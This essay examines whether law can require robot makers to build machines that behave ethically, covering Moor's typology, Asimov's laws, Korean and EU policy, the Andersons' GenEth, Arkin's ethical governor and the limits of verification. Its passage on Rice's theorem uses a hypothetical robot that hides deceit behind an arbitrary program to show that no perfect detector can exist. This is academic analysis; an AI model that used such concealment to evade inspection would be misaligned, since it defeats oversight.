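# Whether robot makers can be legally required to build machines that behave ethically, given moral disagreement

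## What it would mean to require machines that behave well

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines choose their actions by ethical standards. For most of the field's history, philosophers and computer scientists asked what engineers could build. Some writers and governments now also ask whether the law should require the companies that design, train or manufacture robots and other autonomous systems (their "makers") to build machines that behave ethically. This ethical-behaviour duty would go beyond the physical safety duties that makers of cars and toasters already have. The main obstacle is that people use moral words in several senses and hold values that no machine could satisfy all at once, so it is unclear what lawmakers should write.

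If an elderly woman who lives alone refuses the heart tablet her care robot brings each morning, the robot could accept her refusal and leave, ask again in an hour, or message her nurse or her son. A maker could also program it to withhold her breakfast until she swallows the tablet, or to stir the tablet into her porridge. A safety engineer might pass all of these designs, since the arm does not pinch and the dose is correct. But the maker has to choose one, because the software will do something when she refuses. Which response could a law require?

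### How law binds a maker

Governments can act before a robot is sold or after it causes harm. Before the sale, they can forbid a maker to sell a robot until a regulator has tested and approved it. They can also pass laws or regulations that require makers to comply with technical standards, which are not otherwise binding. Committees of engineers write most of these standards, and the International Organization for Standardization has a committee just for robotics.

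Product liability, the maker's legal duty to pay for harm that a defective product causes, applies after the harm is done. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking for new European law on robots, examined the 1985 directive on product liability, which required an injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The Parliament doubted that this would work for robots that learn from experience and so behave in ways nobody foresaw. It asked for a study of two alternatives. Under strict liability, the victim proves only the damage and its link to the robot's harmful functioning. A "risk management" approach places liability on whoever could have reduced the risk.

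An advantage of liability is that nobody needs to write an ethical code beforehand, but it fits the care robot badly. If the robot accepts the woman's refusal to take her tablet and she has a stroke, there is damage, but a court must still decide whether accepting her refusal was a defect, which is the original moral question. If the robot hides the tablet in her porridge and her heart does well, she may have no damage to prove.

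Approval and mandatory standards need a written rule, and the form of the rule determines how much of the moral question the lawmakers settle themselves. With a design standard, they say what features a product must have. For the care robot, a clause of this kind could read:

> A medication robot must have a refusal button within the patient's reach and no device that can mix a tablet into food or drink.

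If the law bans hiding tablets in porridge, an inspector can check that a robot complies while it is switched off. The maker needs no moral opinion of its own, because lawmakers have already made the judgment. But the clause covers only the tricks its drafters thought of, so a robot that withheld breakfast instead would pass.

With a performance standard, lawmakers say what result the product must achieve and leave the means to the maker:

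> When a patient who understands the consequences refuses a dose, the robot must not use force, threats or deception to make her take it. If missing the dose could endanger her life, the robot must alert a nurse within ten minutes.

The breakfast robot violates this clause. An inspector can time the alert with a stopwatch, but other parts of the clause take judgement, such as whether the woman understands the consequences or whether a robot that truthfully mentions strokes is threatening her. A clause like "the robot must respect the patient" would have the form of a performance standard but leave an inspector with nothing to measure.

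A process requirement is a rule about the steps a maker must take:

> Before sale, the maker must ask patients, relatives and nurses how the robot should respond to a refusal, write down the response it chose and its reasons, and keep those records for ten years.

Legislators who cannot agree on the right response can still agree on this requirement. But a maker could meet it and still sell the porridge robot, as long as it had the required documentation.

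### How much ethics inside the machine

These clauses differ in how much reasoning they would require of the robot. Leaving out a food mixer requires none, while recognising an informed refusal requires a good deal. The usual vocabulary for this difference comes from the philosopher James Moor, whose *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) sorts machines by their relation to ethics.

An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, whatever its maker intended. Moor's examples include a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and the robot camel jockeys in Qatar that reduced the exploitation of children as riders. He also imagined a program that compares dates using only the last two digits of the year. It works well until 2000 and does harm afterwards, even though its code hasn't changed. A regulator who approved that program in 1995 would have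 found nothing wrong, which is a reason not to rely only on approval before sale.

An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety, built into its design. Moor mentions aircraft alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and cash machines that check the customer's balance and pay out the right amount. The care robot with no food mixer would also be an implicit ethical agent.

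An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Such a care robot might respond differently to a patient who refuses a vitamin than to one who refuses a heart drug. Full ethical agents can do the same, and they also have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. Moor's prime example is a normal adult human.

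Lawmakers gain nothing by requiring a care robot to have an ethical impact, since it will have one anyway, though they can make the maker pay when the impact is bad. They already require implicit ethical agents when they require cockpit alarms. They can't require full ethical agents, because no inspector has a test for free will, and Moor thought that goal was too high. That leaves explicit ethical agents as the serious candidate for a new legal duty. Moor thought that stopping at implicit ones meant being "content with too little". When he wrote, explicit ethical robots of any sophistication existed only in fiction. Language models can now discuss a moral case and give reasons for a choice, so requiring explicit ethical agents is more plausible as an engineering goal.

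A legal requirement for robots to behave ethically would still need a test of whether they do. Moor suggested comparing a robot's decisions with those of people or asking the robot to justify them, and he preferred justifications because people often disagree about the decisions. Justifications may be enough for philosophical purposes, but a regulator would have to grade how persuasive a machine's reasons are, and a machine can give good reasons that played no part in what it did.

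Moor added that a robot may be competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she may still justifiably prefer to choose it herself. Similarly, in the case of the tablet, a care robot could judge the medical risk perfectly and still be wrong to override her. So a duty to build machines that make good moral decisions doesn't settle which decisions to leave to them.

### Three difficulties with values

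The complaint that people "disagree about ethics" covers several different problems, and someone drafting a law would have to treat them differently.

Ambiguity of values means that a moral word can have several senses, even for one person. Suppose the law forbids the robot to harm the patient. Her son might say on Monday that the robot harmed her by letting her skip a tablet, and on Tuesday that it harmed her by nagging her until she cried, without noticing that he had used the word in two senses. Drafters commonly address this by defining the term, so that the maker knows which sense applies, even if the definition is a poor one.

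A person's own values can conflict even when every term is clearly defined. The woman wants to live long enough to see her granddaughter marry, but she also wants a clear head, and the tablet makes her drowsy. A drafter could rank these values for everyone, or require the robot to ask her which matters more today and act on her answer. Asking her leaves the choice with her, at least while she is well enough to make it.

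People's values are incompatible when no single course of action can satisfy them all. The woman believes that what she swallows is her own affair, while her son, who is paying for the robot, believes that a family must keep its mother alive even against her wishes. The robot can't satisfy both, because keeping her refusal private goes against his values and reporting it goes against hers. Each of them can be clear and consistent, so asking them both only confirms the conflict. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whose values give way, and needs some right to make that decision.

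This last difficulty is the hardest for a law requiring machines to behave ethically. Better drafting can reduce ambiguity, and asking the user a well-placed question can deal with many conflicts within one person. Neither gives a legislature the authority to choose between the mother and the son, although legislatures do make such choices in other fields, such as medical consent.

### From Asimov to the European Parliament

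The best-known rules for robots are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he set out in the 1942 short story "Runaround". A robot must not injure a human being or stand by while one comes to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so breaks either of the other two. The law professor Ian Kerr, in *minding the machines*, describes the laws as part of Asimov's effort to calm what he called the "Frankenstein complex", a fear of robots. The laws are imprinted in every robot's brain in the stories, but they have never bound a real manufacturer.

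The laws would also work badly. Moor points out that robots under the First Law might have to roam the world preventing harm, and that a robot assistant might block its owner's plans because they carried some risk. If the woman with the tablet told the robot to go away, her order would rank below its duty to prevent harm, so the robot could not obey it. If coercing her also counts as injury, the First Law forbids both coercing her and leaving her alone.

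South Korea tried early to turn the idea into policy. In March 2007 its commerce ministry announced a Robot Ethics Charter and promised to complete it that year (TechCentral.ie, *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter*, 2007). The charter was to cover the ethical limits of robot development, the conduct of users, and standards for rebuilding and destroying robots. It would also include guidelines on ethical standards to program into the machines (National Geographic News, *Robot Code of Ethics to Prevent Android Abuse, Protect Humans*, 2007), which is close to a duty to build robots that behave ethically. A 12-member task force of scientists, doctors and psychologists was drafting the charter and would probably follow Asimov (Reuters, *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots*, 2007). The government planned to print it in elementary school textbooks.

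The charter was not legally binding. South Korea's *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008) defines it as a code of conduct for the people who develop, manufacture and use robots, and Article 18 provides that the government "may" enact it. *The Threat of AI and Our Response* (Hwang and Park, 2020) still listed the March 2007 text as a draft. Scholars had offered a revised version in 2018, but as of 2024 the government had no formal plan to adopt the charter.

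Article 18 remains in the October 2025 version of the statute published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025). The statute now also has a chapter on outdoor mobile robots, such as delivery machines, with safety certification and an obligation to buy insurance. These rules date from November 2023, according to Morrison Foerster's *South Korea* guide. So the Korean legislature gave robot makers binding rules on safety and left the ethics charter optional. The government has also continued to write principles. In August 2026 it completed a set of seven for AI in general, which name users as well as companies as responsible parties, according to Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026).

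The European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics on 16 February 2017, by 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, according to its procedure summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. Its members reasoned that Asimov's laws cannot be turned into machine code, so the duty to follow them must fall on the designers, producers and operators of robots rather than on the machines.

The European Parliament proposed a charter with a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. Review by ethics committees is a process requirement. The Parliament also wanted advanced robots to have a "black box" that records every transaction and the logic behind each decision, which is a design standard. Its proposal that someone should always be able to give the reasons for any AI-aided decision with a substantial effect on people's lives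 is closer to a performance standard.

The Parliament was much less definite about what the robot should do. It named beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice as guiding principles, along with dignity, privacy and a long list of other values, but the paragraph listing them does not rank them. Beneficence gives the maker of the care robot a reason to have it keep urging the woman to take the tablet, while autonomy gives a reason to have it stop.

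The resolution did not bind makers either. It was a request to the European Commission, which proposes European Union laws, and the Commission could refuse if it gave its reasons, as EUbusiness explained before the vote. The Parliament wanted to begin with civil liability, and it asked for guidelines and codes of conduct alongside any legislation. It also asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. That could have relieved makers of some responsibility, though the Parliament insisted that, for the time being, a human must be held responsible. Officials have since tried to write ethical requirements into a German statute on driverless cars and a Chinese standard for humanoid robots.

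### Four positions on the proposal

Some machine ethicists want makers to build ethical principles into the machine, so that it can deal with cases its designers did not foresee. Sceptics answer that people disagree too deeply about morality for anyone to write a duty that a maker could follow and a court could apply. Others would hold makers to existing law instead of to morality. Their view is close to the principles that British research councils published in 2011, which treat robots as tools and humans as the responsible parties. A fourth group would settle the values by a procedure, either by putting the result of a vote into every machine or by letting each user choose a setting.

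## The case for requiring ethical principles inside the machine

Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, have worked out the fullest version of the view that robots should carry ethical principles in their software. They argue that companies are already building machines that act on their own, and that even the routine actions of these machines can be right or wrong. In *Robot Be Good*, an article in Scientific American, they imagine two residents of a care home who both want the television remote. The robot gives it to one and explains to the other that she watched her favourite show the day before. In *Machine Ethics*, a book they edited, they discuss a robot that promises to remind its owner when her programme is on. The robot then needs a way to tell when another duty matters more than keeping that promise.

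No programmer can foresee all such situations. A maker could forbid the robot to do anything ethically sensitive, but a care robot under that rule would be of little use. The Andersons therefore want robots to apply general principles to cases nobody planned for, which would make them explicit ethical agents in Moor's sense. They also think preventing harm is too narrow a goal. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, contains replies from eight researchers to critics who see no good reason to build moral machines. In their contribution, the Andersons describe a robot that rightly pushes a small child over, hurting him a little, to stop him running in front of a car.

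This view leads easily to a duty to build machines that behave ethically. The Andersons write that machines which treat people unacceptably "will not, and should not, be tolerated", and they blame a machine's misconduct on the people who designed and built it. If nobody insists on ethical principles, the machines will still reach the market, with whatever priorities their programmers happened to give them.

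### Acting only where ethicists agree

The Andersons believe that when ethicists disagree about the right conduct, machines "should not be allowed to make autonomous decisions at all", and a human should decide instead. They expect this to leave machines plenty to do, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018).

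This argument has some merit. A nurse has to weigh a patient's wishes against her own need for sleep, and people disagree about how far she may favour herself. That disagreement doesn't arise with a care robot, because it doesn't get tired. But this doesn't resolve the mother and son's quarrel over the heart tablet, which wasn't about what the robot was owed.

A statute could apply the consensus condition by having regulators list the decisions on which ethicists agree and require makers to build in the agreed principle for each. The machine would have to hand every other decision to a person. Lawmakers could then regulate a robot that fetches pills without first settling whether euthanasia is ethical.

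### From judgements to a principle

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that turns ethicists' judgements into a principle a robot can follow. An ethicist enters a type of dilemma with two possible actions, then a series of cases in which ethicists agree on the better action. For each case she names the features that matter, such as harm or respect for autonomy. The program infers a duty to minimise or maximise each feature. Each action gets a whole-number score on each duty, which is positive if the action satisfies the duty, negative if it violates it and zero if the duty isn't involved. These are prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for duties that bind us unless a weightier one overrides them.

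The program then subtracts one action's scores from the other's. It starts with a principle so loose that every action counts as preferable to every other, and tightens it by raising the minimum difference required on each duty. It stops when, in every case, the principle counts the action the ethicist chose as preferable and doesn't count the other action as preferable. If one set of minimums can't do this, the program adds another set as an alternative.

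A companion paper, *GENETH*, works through a robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine. She refuses, and the robot must either notify an overseer, such as her doctor, or leave her alone. Suppose she will come to harm without the dose. Notifying scores +1 for avoiding harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, while not notifying scores −1 and +1. Subtracting gives +2 on harm and −2 on autonomy. The ethicist judged three such refusals, with these differences in favour of notifying:

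| If she misses the dose | Avoiding harm | Providing benefit | Respecting autonomy | Ethicist's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She comes to harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | Notify |
| She is less comfortable | 0 | +2 | −2 | Do not notify |
| Debilitating symptoms persist | 0 | +4 | −2 | Notify |

The last two rows originally had the same scores and opposite answers. The program flagged the contradiction and asked the ethicist to change an answer or find a difference between the cases. She decided that relief from debilitating symptoms was a bigger benefit than comfort, and widened the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2. From the three cases the program derived this principle, in which Δ stands for the difference between the two actions' scores. One action is preferable to the other if

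> Δharm ≥ 1, or Δbenefit ≥ 3, or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1).

The threshold of 3 for benefit falls between the +2 that did not justify notifying and the +4 that did. The clause in brackets protects the patient's autonomy. Reversing the signs in the second row tests whether leaving her alone is better when only her comfort is at stake. This gives 0 on harm, −2 on benefit and +2 on autonomy. All three conditions hold, so the robot leaves her alone.

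The ethicist then entered a case in which the patient would lose only a little comfort but did not respond to the reminder. The scores matched those of the patient who refused a comfort dose, but this time the ethicist wanted the robot to notify. To resolve the contradiction, she added a duty to maximise interaction, on which notifying scored 2 points higher, and the program added the clause Δinteraction ≥ 1.

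Under this principle, if the woman refuses her heart tablet, the machine messages her doctor, because missing the tablet harms her and a difference of 1 on harm is enough whatever the effect on her autonomy. Someone who thinks that a competent adult may keep a dangerous refusal to herself would have given a different answer in the first row, and the program would have derived a different principle. The program makes a set of judgements consistent and extends them to new cases, but all the moral content comes from whoever enters the cases. The Andersons count it as an advantage that the program shows exactly whether people disagree over which features matter, how strongly a feature is present or how much weight it deserves. It could show the mother and son that they differ over weight, but a legislature would still have to decide whose weighting to adopt.

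The Andersons put an early version of the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot. A doctor told the robot when the medicine was due, how much harm or lost benefit could follow from missing it, and how long that would take. Nao then reminded the patient as the stakes rose, and emailed the overseer only when she could be harmed or lose a considerable benefit. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) extended the approach to six actions and seven duties, including a duty to keep the battery charged. In one example, the robot reminds the patient instead of notifying the overseer, because reminding scores +1 for honouring commitments, while notifying scores −1 on that duty and −2 on autonomy.

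### How well the principles matched ethicists' answers

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles by asking five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions and comparing their answers with the program's. The questions covered medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and cars that can take control from a bad driver. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88%), and on every question most of them did.

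This evidence is weaker than it looks. About 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, so agreement on those mostly shows that other ethicists shared the original judgements. The project's own ethicist was one of the five and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, and the one who agreed least often did so 75% of the time. Five people are also too few to establish a consensus in a profession.

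The disagreements were mostly on questions about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who refuses treatment. The Andersons reply that nobody is likely to give a machine such a sensitive decision. But a care robot makes much the same decision when it chooses whether to ask again after someone refuses a pill.

The driving cases show how much the results of applying a principle depend on the information the car has. In one, the driver is speeding with a passenger who needs a hospital, and the ethicist wants the car to leave him in control. The car identifies the emergency from the satnav, which is set for a hospital, so it would also leave control with a surgeon who is speeding because he is late for work.

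### Arkin and the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that military robots can use the judgements already written into the rules for soldiers. Governments negotiated the Geneva Conventions, which every state has ratified, and armies issue rules of engagement that tell soldiers when they may fire. A maker could build these limits into a weapon without consulting a panel of philosophers.

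Arkin's design is an "ethical governor", named after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits (Zyga, 2012, *How to make ethical robots*). *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes the governor as a separate module that intercepts the weapon's proposed actions. When an action could kill, the governor gathers evidence about the situation, puts it into logical form, and compares it with a list of prohibitions and obligations. If the action would break a prohibition or leave an obligation unmet, the governor vetoes it. Otherwise, it looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release point most likely to hit the target with the least damage to anything else.

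All of this depends on the weapon identifying its targets correctly. Arkin's team called it "a major assumption" that a machine could tell targets apart accurately in the fog of war, and their case studies supplied the relevant information in advance. A governor that mistakes a farmer with a shovel for a fighter with a rifle will treat a civilian as a combatant, even if it applies the Geneva Conventions correctly in every other respect. Arkin lists perception among the unsolved problems, along with cultural differences and the difficulty of defining ethical behaviour in many fields.

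A separate problem is that the laws of war require judgement. They forbid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage, but they don't specify how much harm destroying a bridge, for example, would justify. Two conscientious commanders can read the same rule and decide differently. Because states have agreed on the wording, this is a case of ambiguity of values. A programmer who picks a number for the governor resolves that ambiguity for every weapon that runs the software.

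Still, Arkin's argument shows that a legislature can sometimes borrow a code with more authority than any it could write. Such a code is harder to find for civilian life. Arkin later helped to adapt the governor to monitor conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers for cues such as raised voices, and to intervene with a remark or a gesture. No code with the authority of the Geneva Conventions covers those conversations.

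### How a regulator could check compliance

After a legislature adopts an ethical principle, an inspector still has to find out whether a given robot follows it. The inspector can use test cases, a technique called model checking, or a logical proof.

Test cases are the easiest to use. The inspector presents the robot with a hundred refusals and compares its responses with the approved ones, much as the Andersons did with their 28 questions. Passing gives some reason to expect good behaviour in similar cases, but hardly any reason to expect it in cases that differ in a way the inspector did not think of. A maker who knows the questions can also build a robot to pass the test.

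Model checking covers situations that nobody thought to test. An engineer writes a simplified description of the system, and a program checks whether any state the described system can reach breaks a stated rule. Dennis and Fisher describe how it was used on ETHAN, a decision-making program for unmanned aircraft in emergencies. A planning system gives ETHAN several possible flight plans, each labelled with the ethical principles it would violate, such as not colliding with people or with other aircraft. ETHAN ranks the plans using a policy written for that situation. The model checker confirmed that whenever ETHAN chose a plan that violated a principle, every other available plan was worse.

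That result is strong but narrow. "Worse" means worse according to the policy, so the check would have given the same result for a policy that put aircraft before people. The check also assumes that the plans are labelled correctly. If the planner fails to detect a school below the flight path, ETHAN's choice will still count as verified, even though nobody would approve of it.

With a logical proof, the maker writes the code of conduct in a formal language and derives that the software can never break it. Some logicians have proposed doing this in deontic logic, which has symbols for "obligatory" and "permitted". The maker would prove that the robot takes only permitted actions and carries out all obligatory ones. A proof can cover infinitely many situations, which a search through states usually can't. But such systems don't supply the principles, as Anderson and Anderson point out, so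 a proof that the robot obeys its code of conduct is no evidence that the code is good.

### Whether any procedure can recognise a moral program

Some writers argue that checking of this kind runs into a mathematical limit. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. "Never deceives a patient" appears to be such a property.

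The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose a regulator had a perfect detector of deceitful robots. Someone could then take any program P and build a robot that behaves honestly while running P in the background, but deceives someone by hiding a tablet in their porridge if P ever finishes. This robot is deceitful if and only if P finishes, so the detector would let the regulator determine whether any program finishes. Turing proved that this is impossible, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

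A time limit on the robot's decisions doesn't make the detector reliable. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) shows that even when programs always finish within a number of steps proportional to the length of their input, no procedure can always determine whether some input will make a program carry out a particular instruction, such as operating a switch. A machine judging such software will sometimes give a wrong answer or never give one. In the paper's example, an innocent person may stay locked up indefinitely while the machine tries to reach an answer.

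*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) extends the argument from inspectors to the robots themselves. A computer cannot always determine in advance whether it will find a solution or search forever. The paper treats this as a profound limit on computational ethics, but it is a modest one for the care robot, whose maker can program it to call a nurse if it has not reached a decision within thirty seconds, much as a sensible junior carer would.

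The better reply to the inspection argument is that a regulator only has to judge the robot in front of it, and can refuse any robot whose maker has not made it checkable. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of behaviour. But engineers, they argue, can still construct an unlimited number of models that provably meet it, by combining operations already proved sound. They conclude that makers should build the guarantee into the design from the start. Similarly, building inspectors have no method for deciding whether every conceivable steel structure will stand up, so they ask for one whose loads an engineer can calculate.

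The medicine principle shows how easy the check can be when the program is small. On the scales in *GENETH*, the differences between two actions can take five values for harm, nine for benefit, five for autonomy and five for interaction. A laptop could go through all 1,125 combinations in less than a second. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) distinguishes the problem "do what is moral", which is hard even to state in a form a computer could use, from a specific problem framed by a specific moral theory. Work on ethical machines mostly deals with specific problems, and a statute could do the same.

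Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem does not apply to every trait people might want in a machine, so it is not necessarily impossible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is moral. Even if he is wrong and the theorem rules out a universal test for morality, a law could still require each maker to show that its own machine follows a stated rule.

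### When the behaviour is learned

Neural networks are harder to inspect in practice. GenEth also learns from examples, but it produces clauses that a person can read and trace back to the cases behind them. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its numerical weights, of which a language model has billions, until its outputs fit the training examples. If a maker included the Andersons' cases among those examples, the network might well give the right answers, but an inspector would find no clause in it about harm or autonomy. This is partly why Anderson and Anderson chose rule learning over statistical methods, some of which they considered almost useless for explaining a decision.

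A network of fixed size that reads messages of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs. An inspector could in principle try them all, so Rice's theorem isn't the main obstacle here. But there are far too many possible hundred-word messages for any computer to try, and nobody knows how to group them so that a few checks cover the rest. The inspector has to rely mainly on test cases, despite their weaknesses, and repeat the tests whenever the maker retrains the network.

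The theorem does help a regulator to judge what makers say about their products. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends teaching computing students to check companies' claims against it, since no guarantee for arbitrary programs can be total and anyone who sells one as total is making a false claim. If a maker of care robots offers a tool that certifies any AI model as ethical, an official with that training would know to ask which models and which behaviour the certificate covers.

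Following the advice of Melo and colleagues strictly would keep today's language models out of regulated decisions, because makers train them first and try to correct their behaviour afterwards. A less drastic design, as in Arkin's governor, lets the network propose actions and a small program with written rules veto them. An inspector can check the small program completely and prove that it follows its rules. But the program also needs information about whether the woman has refused her tablet and whether she understands what may happen, and it relies on the network to work that out from what she says. If the network interprets "not now" as "never", the program will apply the correct rule to a refusal she did not make. The regulator would have only test results to show how reliably the network interprets what she says.

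### Whose agreement counts, and how much autonomy is left

The consensus condition must specify whose agreement counts. The Andersons choose ethicists, because they believe in an expertise "that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, reject this foundation. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details of a situation changed people's intuitions, and argue that ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. They admit that their evidence about ethicists is indirect, because it comes from studies of whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs.

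A more practical worry is how the Andersons established agreement. In their early medical work, they took the right answers from the writings of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. That is reasonable for a prototype, but a law would need a rule for appointing the ethicists, a threshold for agreement and some way to appeal. Whoever appoints the panel could also strongly influence what it agrees on. For example, a panel of Catholic bioethicists and a panel of secular ones could each reach a consensus, but on different conclusions.

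Even the leading advocates of built-in ethics differ about care robots. According to Zyga, Arkin and his co-authors think a robot may be justified in deceiving patients with Alzheimer's disease in order to treat them. The Andersons think it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into believing that a robot has feelings for them. Someone could consistently accept the first kind of lie and reject the second. But a regulator listing the decisions that experts agree on would have difficulty determining from their views whether to include hiding a tablet in an Alzheimer's patient's porridge.

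Hooker and Kim would replace intuitions with a test derived from Kant. To pass, a person must be able to believe that her reasons for acting would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. An ambulance driver who uses the siren to get to a meeting with his boss fails the test, because if all drivers did this, the city would crack down and he could no longer get away with it. The test requires no panel, but it does require everyone to accept a Kantian account of ethics, which many moral philosophers do not. People would therefore disagree about ethical theories instead of particular cases.

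They also object to scoring autonomy. If sending an innocent manager to prison would benefit ten thousand shareholders, they say, the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to rule it out. GenEth would not need such a score, because it compares each duty with a threshold instead of adding up scores. Still, the objection shows that a principle learned from one patient and her own medicine provides no basis for deciding cases where one person is harmed to benefit others, so a regulator would have to approve each principle for a stated use.

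The consensus condition also raises the question of how much it would leave for machines to do. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 ethical machines, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) object that a machine that stands aside has not avoided the moral problem, because declining to act is also a choice. People lose whatever good the machine would have done, such as preventing road deaths, which driverless cars might do. Fabio Fossa, who co-wrote with the Andersons in 2019, adds that machines that freeze at every moral choice would lose much of their appeal.

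Handing a decision over to a human works well when there is time. The care robot can call a nurse and wait ten minutes. The nurse may know no better than the robot what to do about the tablet, but she can talk to the woman and answer for her decision. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second, and a passenger who has been reading can't make a considered moral decision in the two seconds before a crash. Here the condition means either keeping the car off the road or letting it act without consensus.

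It also matters whether the condition applies to whole fields or to single decisions. If one disputed question is enough to close a field to robots, they cannot be used in elderly care, because ethicists disagree about deceiving people with dementia. If the condition applies to single decisions, the robot has to recognise when a decision is disputed, which takes some moral understanding. For example, a robot that mistakes a frightened refusal for a routine one will not call the nurse.

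Adam Poulsen, another of the 2019 researchers, suggests a narrower arrangement in which makers set safety limits in advance and let the machine make ethical choices only within them. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls, out of respect for her independence, but takes them back when she is about to hit someone. A legislature could write that limit into law today, because few people would defend her right to hit someone. It would be much harder to write a clause for a user who wants to go to the pub against her doctor's advice.

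## The case that moral disagreement makes the duty impossible to write

Sceptics think that most clauses worth adding to the law would be as hard to write as the one about the pub. People agree that a wheelchair must not run anyone over, but makers already have safety duties that cover this. They begin to disagree where an ethical-behaviour duty would require something new. The sceptics' argument runs as follows:

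1. Lawmakers who impose a duty must say what it requires.
2. Nobody can say what ethical behaviour requires without choosing among values.
3. People's values are ambiguous and incompatible.
4. So any text either leaves the choice of values open, and is empty, or makes the choice, and imposes some people's morality on the rest.

Sceptics who conclude that lawmakers should not write the duty at all must also assume that imposing a morality on people who reject it is illegitimate. Much of the argument's force comes from this assumption, though it is easy to leave unstated.

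### Where the premises come from

The argument combines points from several writers, some of whom would reject its conclusion. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) write that "prescriptions of good behaviour suffice for people" but that machines need algorithms. They argue that an engineer must choose one interpretation of an abstract guideline to build it into a machine, and that choosing a set of principles means settling old philosophical disputes ad hoc. Dennis and Fisher add that there is no consensus on which moral values matter most or how to decide between competing rules.

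Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose book *Moral Machines* helped to establish the field, ask whose morality engineers should implement. Philosophy Now's *The Conscience Of The Machine* lists the same question among the basic ones in machine ethics. Wallach and Allen also doubt that a machine could apply a whole ethical theory. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book quotes them calling such theorizing "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". They still want engineers to build moral machines, by combining principles with learning.

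Yampolskiy and Fox argue in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2014) that nobody could select a single moral code "to the satisfaction of humanity as a whole", and that no one person's or culture's values could serve for everyone. They would replace most of machine ethics with a science of safety engineering. Miles Brundage makes a more moderate argument in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), that machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely but cannot guarantee it, partly because of the nature of ethics itself.

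The roboticist Hans Moravec recommended laws requiring every artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, to have programming that makes it safe and subservient to human desires. His proposal appears in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of ideas for controlling AGI. The wording leaves open whose desires count, so the maker of a care robot could not use it to decide whether the robot should side with a mother or her son when they disagree about a heart tablet.

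Weng and colleagues proposed a "legal machine language", in which governments would write statutes as formal statements of what a robot may and may not do, so that makers could program them directly into their robots. Such statutes would leave nothing to interpretation, but legislators would have to choose between the mother and the son themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy find the same two problems in Asimov's laws, which are too ambiguous to implement and, when defined exactly, contradict each other in many situations.

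### Three readings of "do not harm"

Suppose a statute prohibits home-support robots from harming their users, and a woman with weak lungs asks her robot to fetch her cigarettes.

"Harm" could mean bodily injury that the robot itself inflicts, which is roughly what a machine-safety engineer worries about. Under this definition, the robot would bring someone a packet of cigarettes, because carrying it across a room injures nobody.

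A doctor might count anything that damages her health as harm. The robot would then be contributing to harm, so it would refuse. If the duty also covers harm through inaction, as Asimov's First Law does, the robot might have to throw the packet away.

Many lawyers and liberal philosophers hold that nobody wrongs a person by helping her take a risk she understands and accepts. On this view, the robot would fetch the cigarettes only after checking that she knows what smoking does to her lungs. Dennis and Fisher similarly suggest a home-support robot that confirms the owner knows the dangers and then lets her smoke.

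All three readings are reasonable, and a drafter could end the ambiguity by writing one of them into the statute. But whichever one she picks also determines what happens to the cigarettes, so she still has to decide whether health matters more than freedom when the two conflict.

Stating a principle precisely can destroy agreement that seemed solid. Fox thinks people might overwhelmingly agree on a few things they want from intelligent machines, but he treats stating these precisely enough for a machine as a separate problem. He quotes Bertrand Russell's warning that "everything precise is so remote from everything that we normally think" that we can't suppose it is what we meant. Nearly everyone would support "do not harm", but many would stop supporting it if they learned it meant a robot throwing away an old woman's cigarettes.

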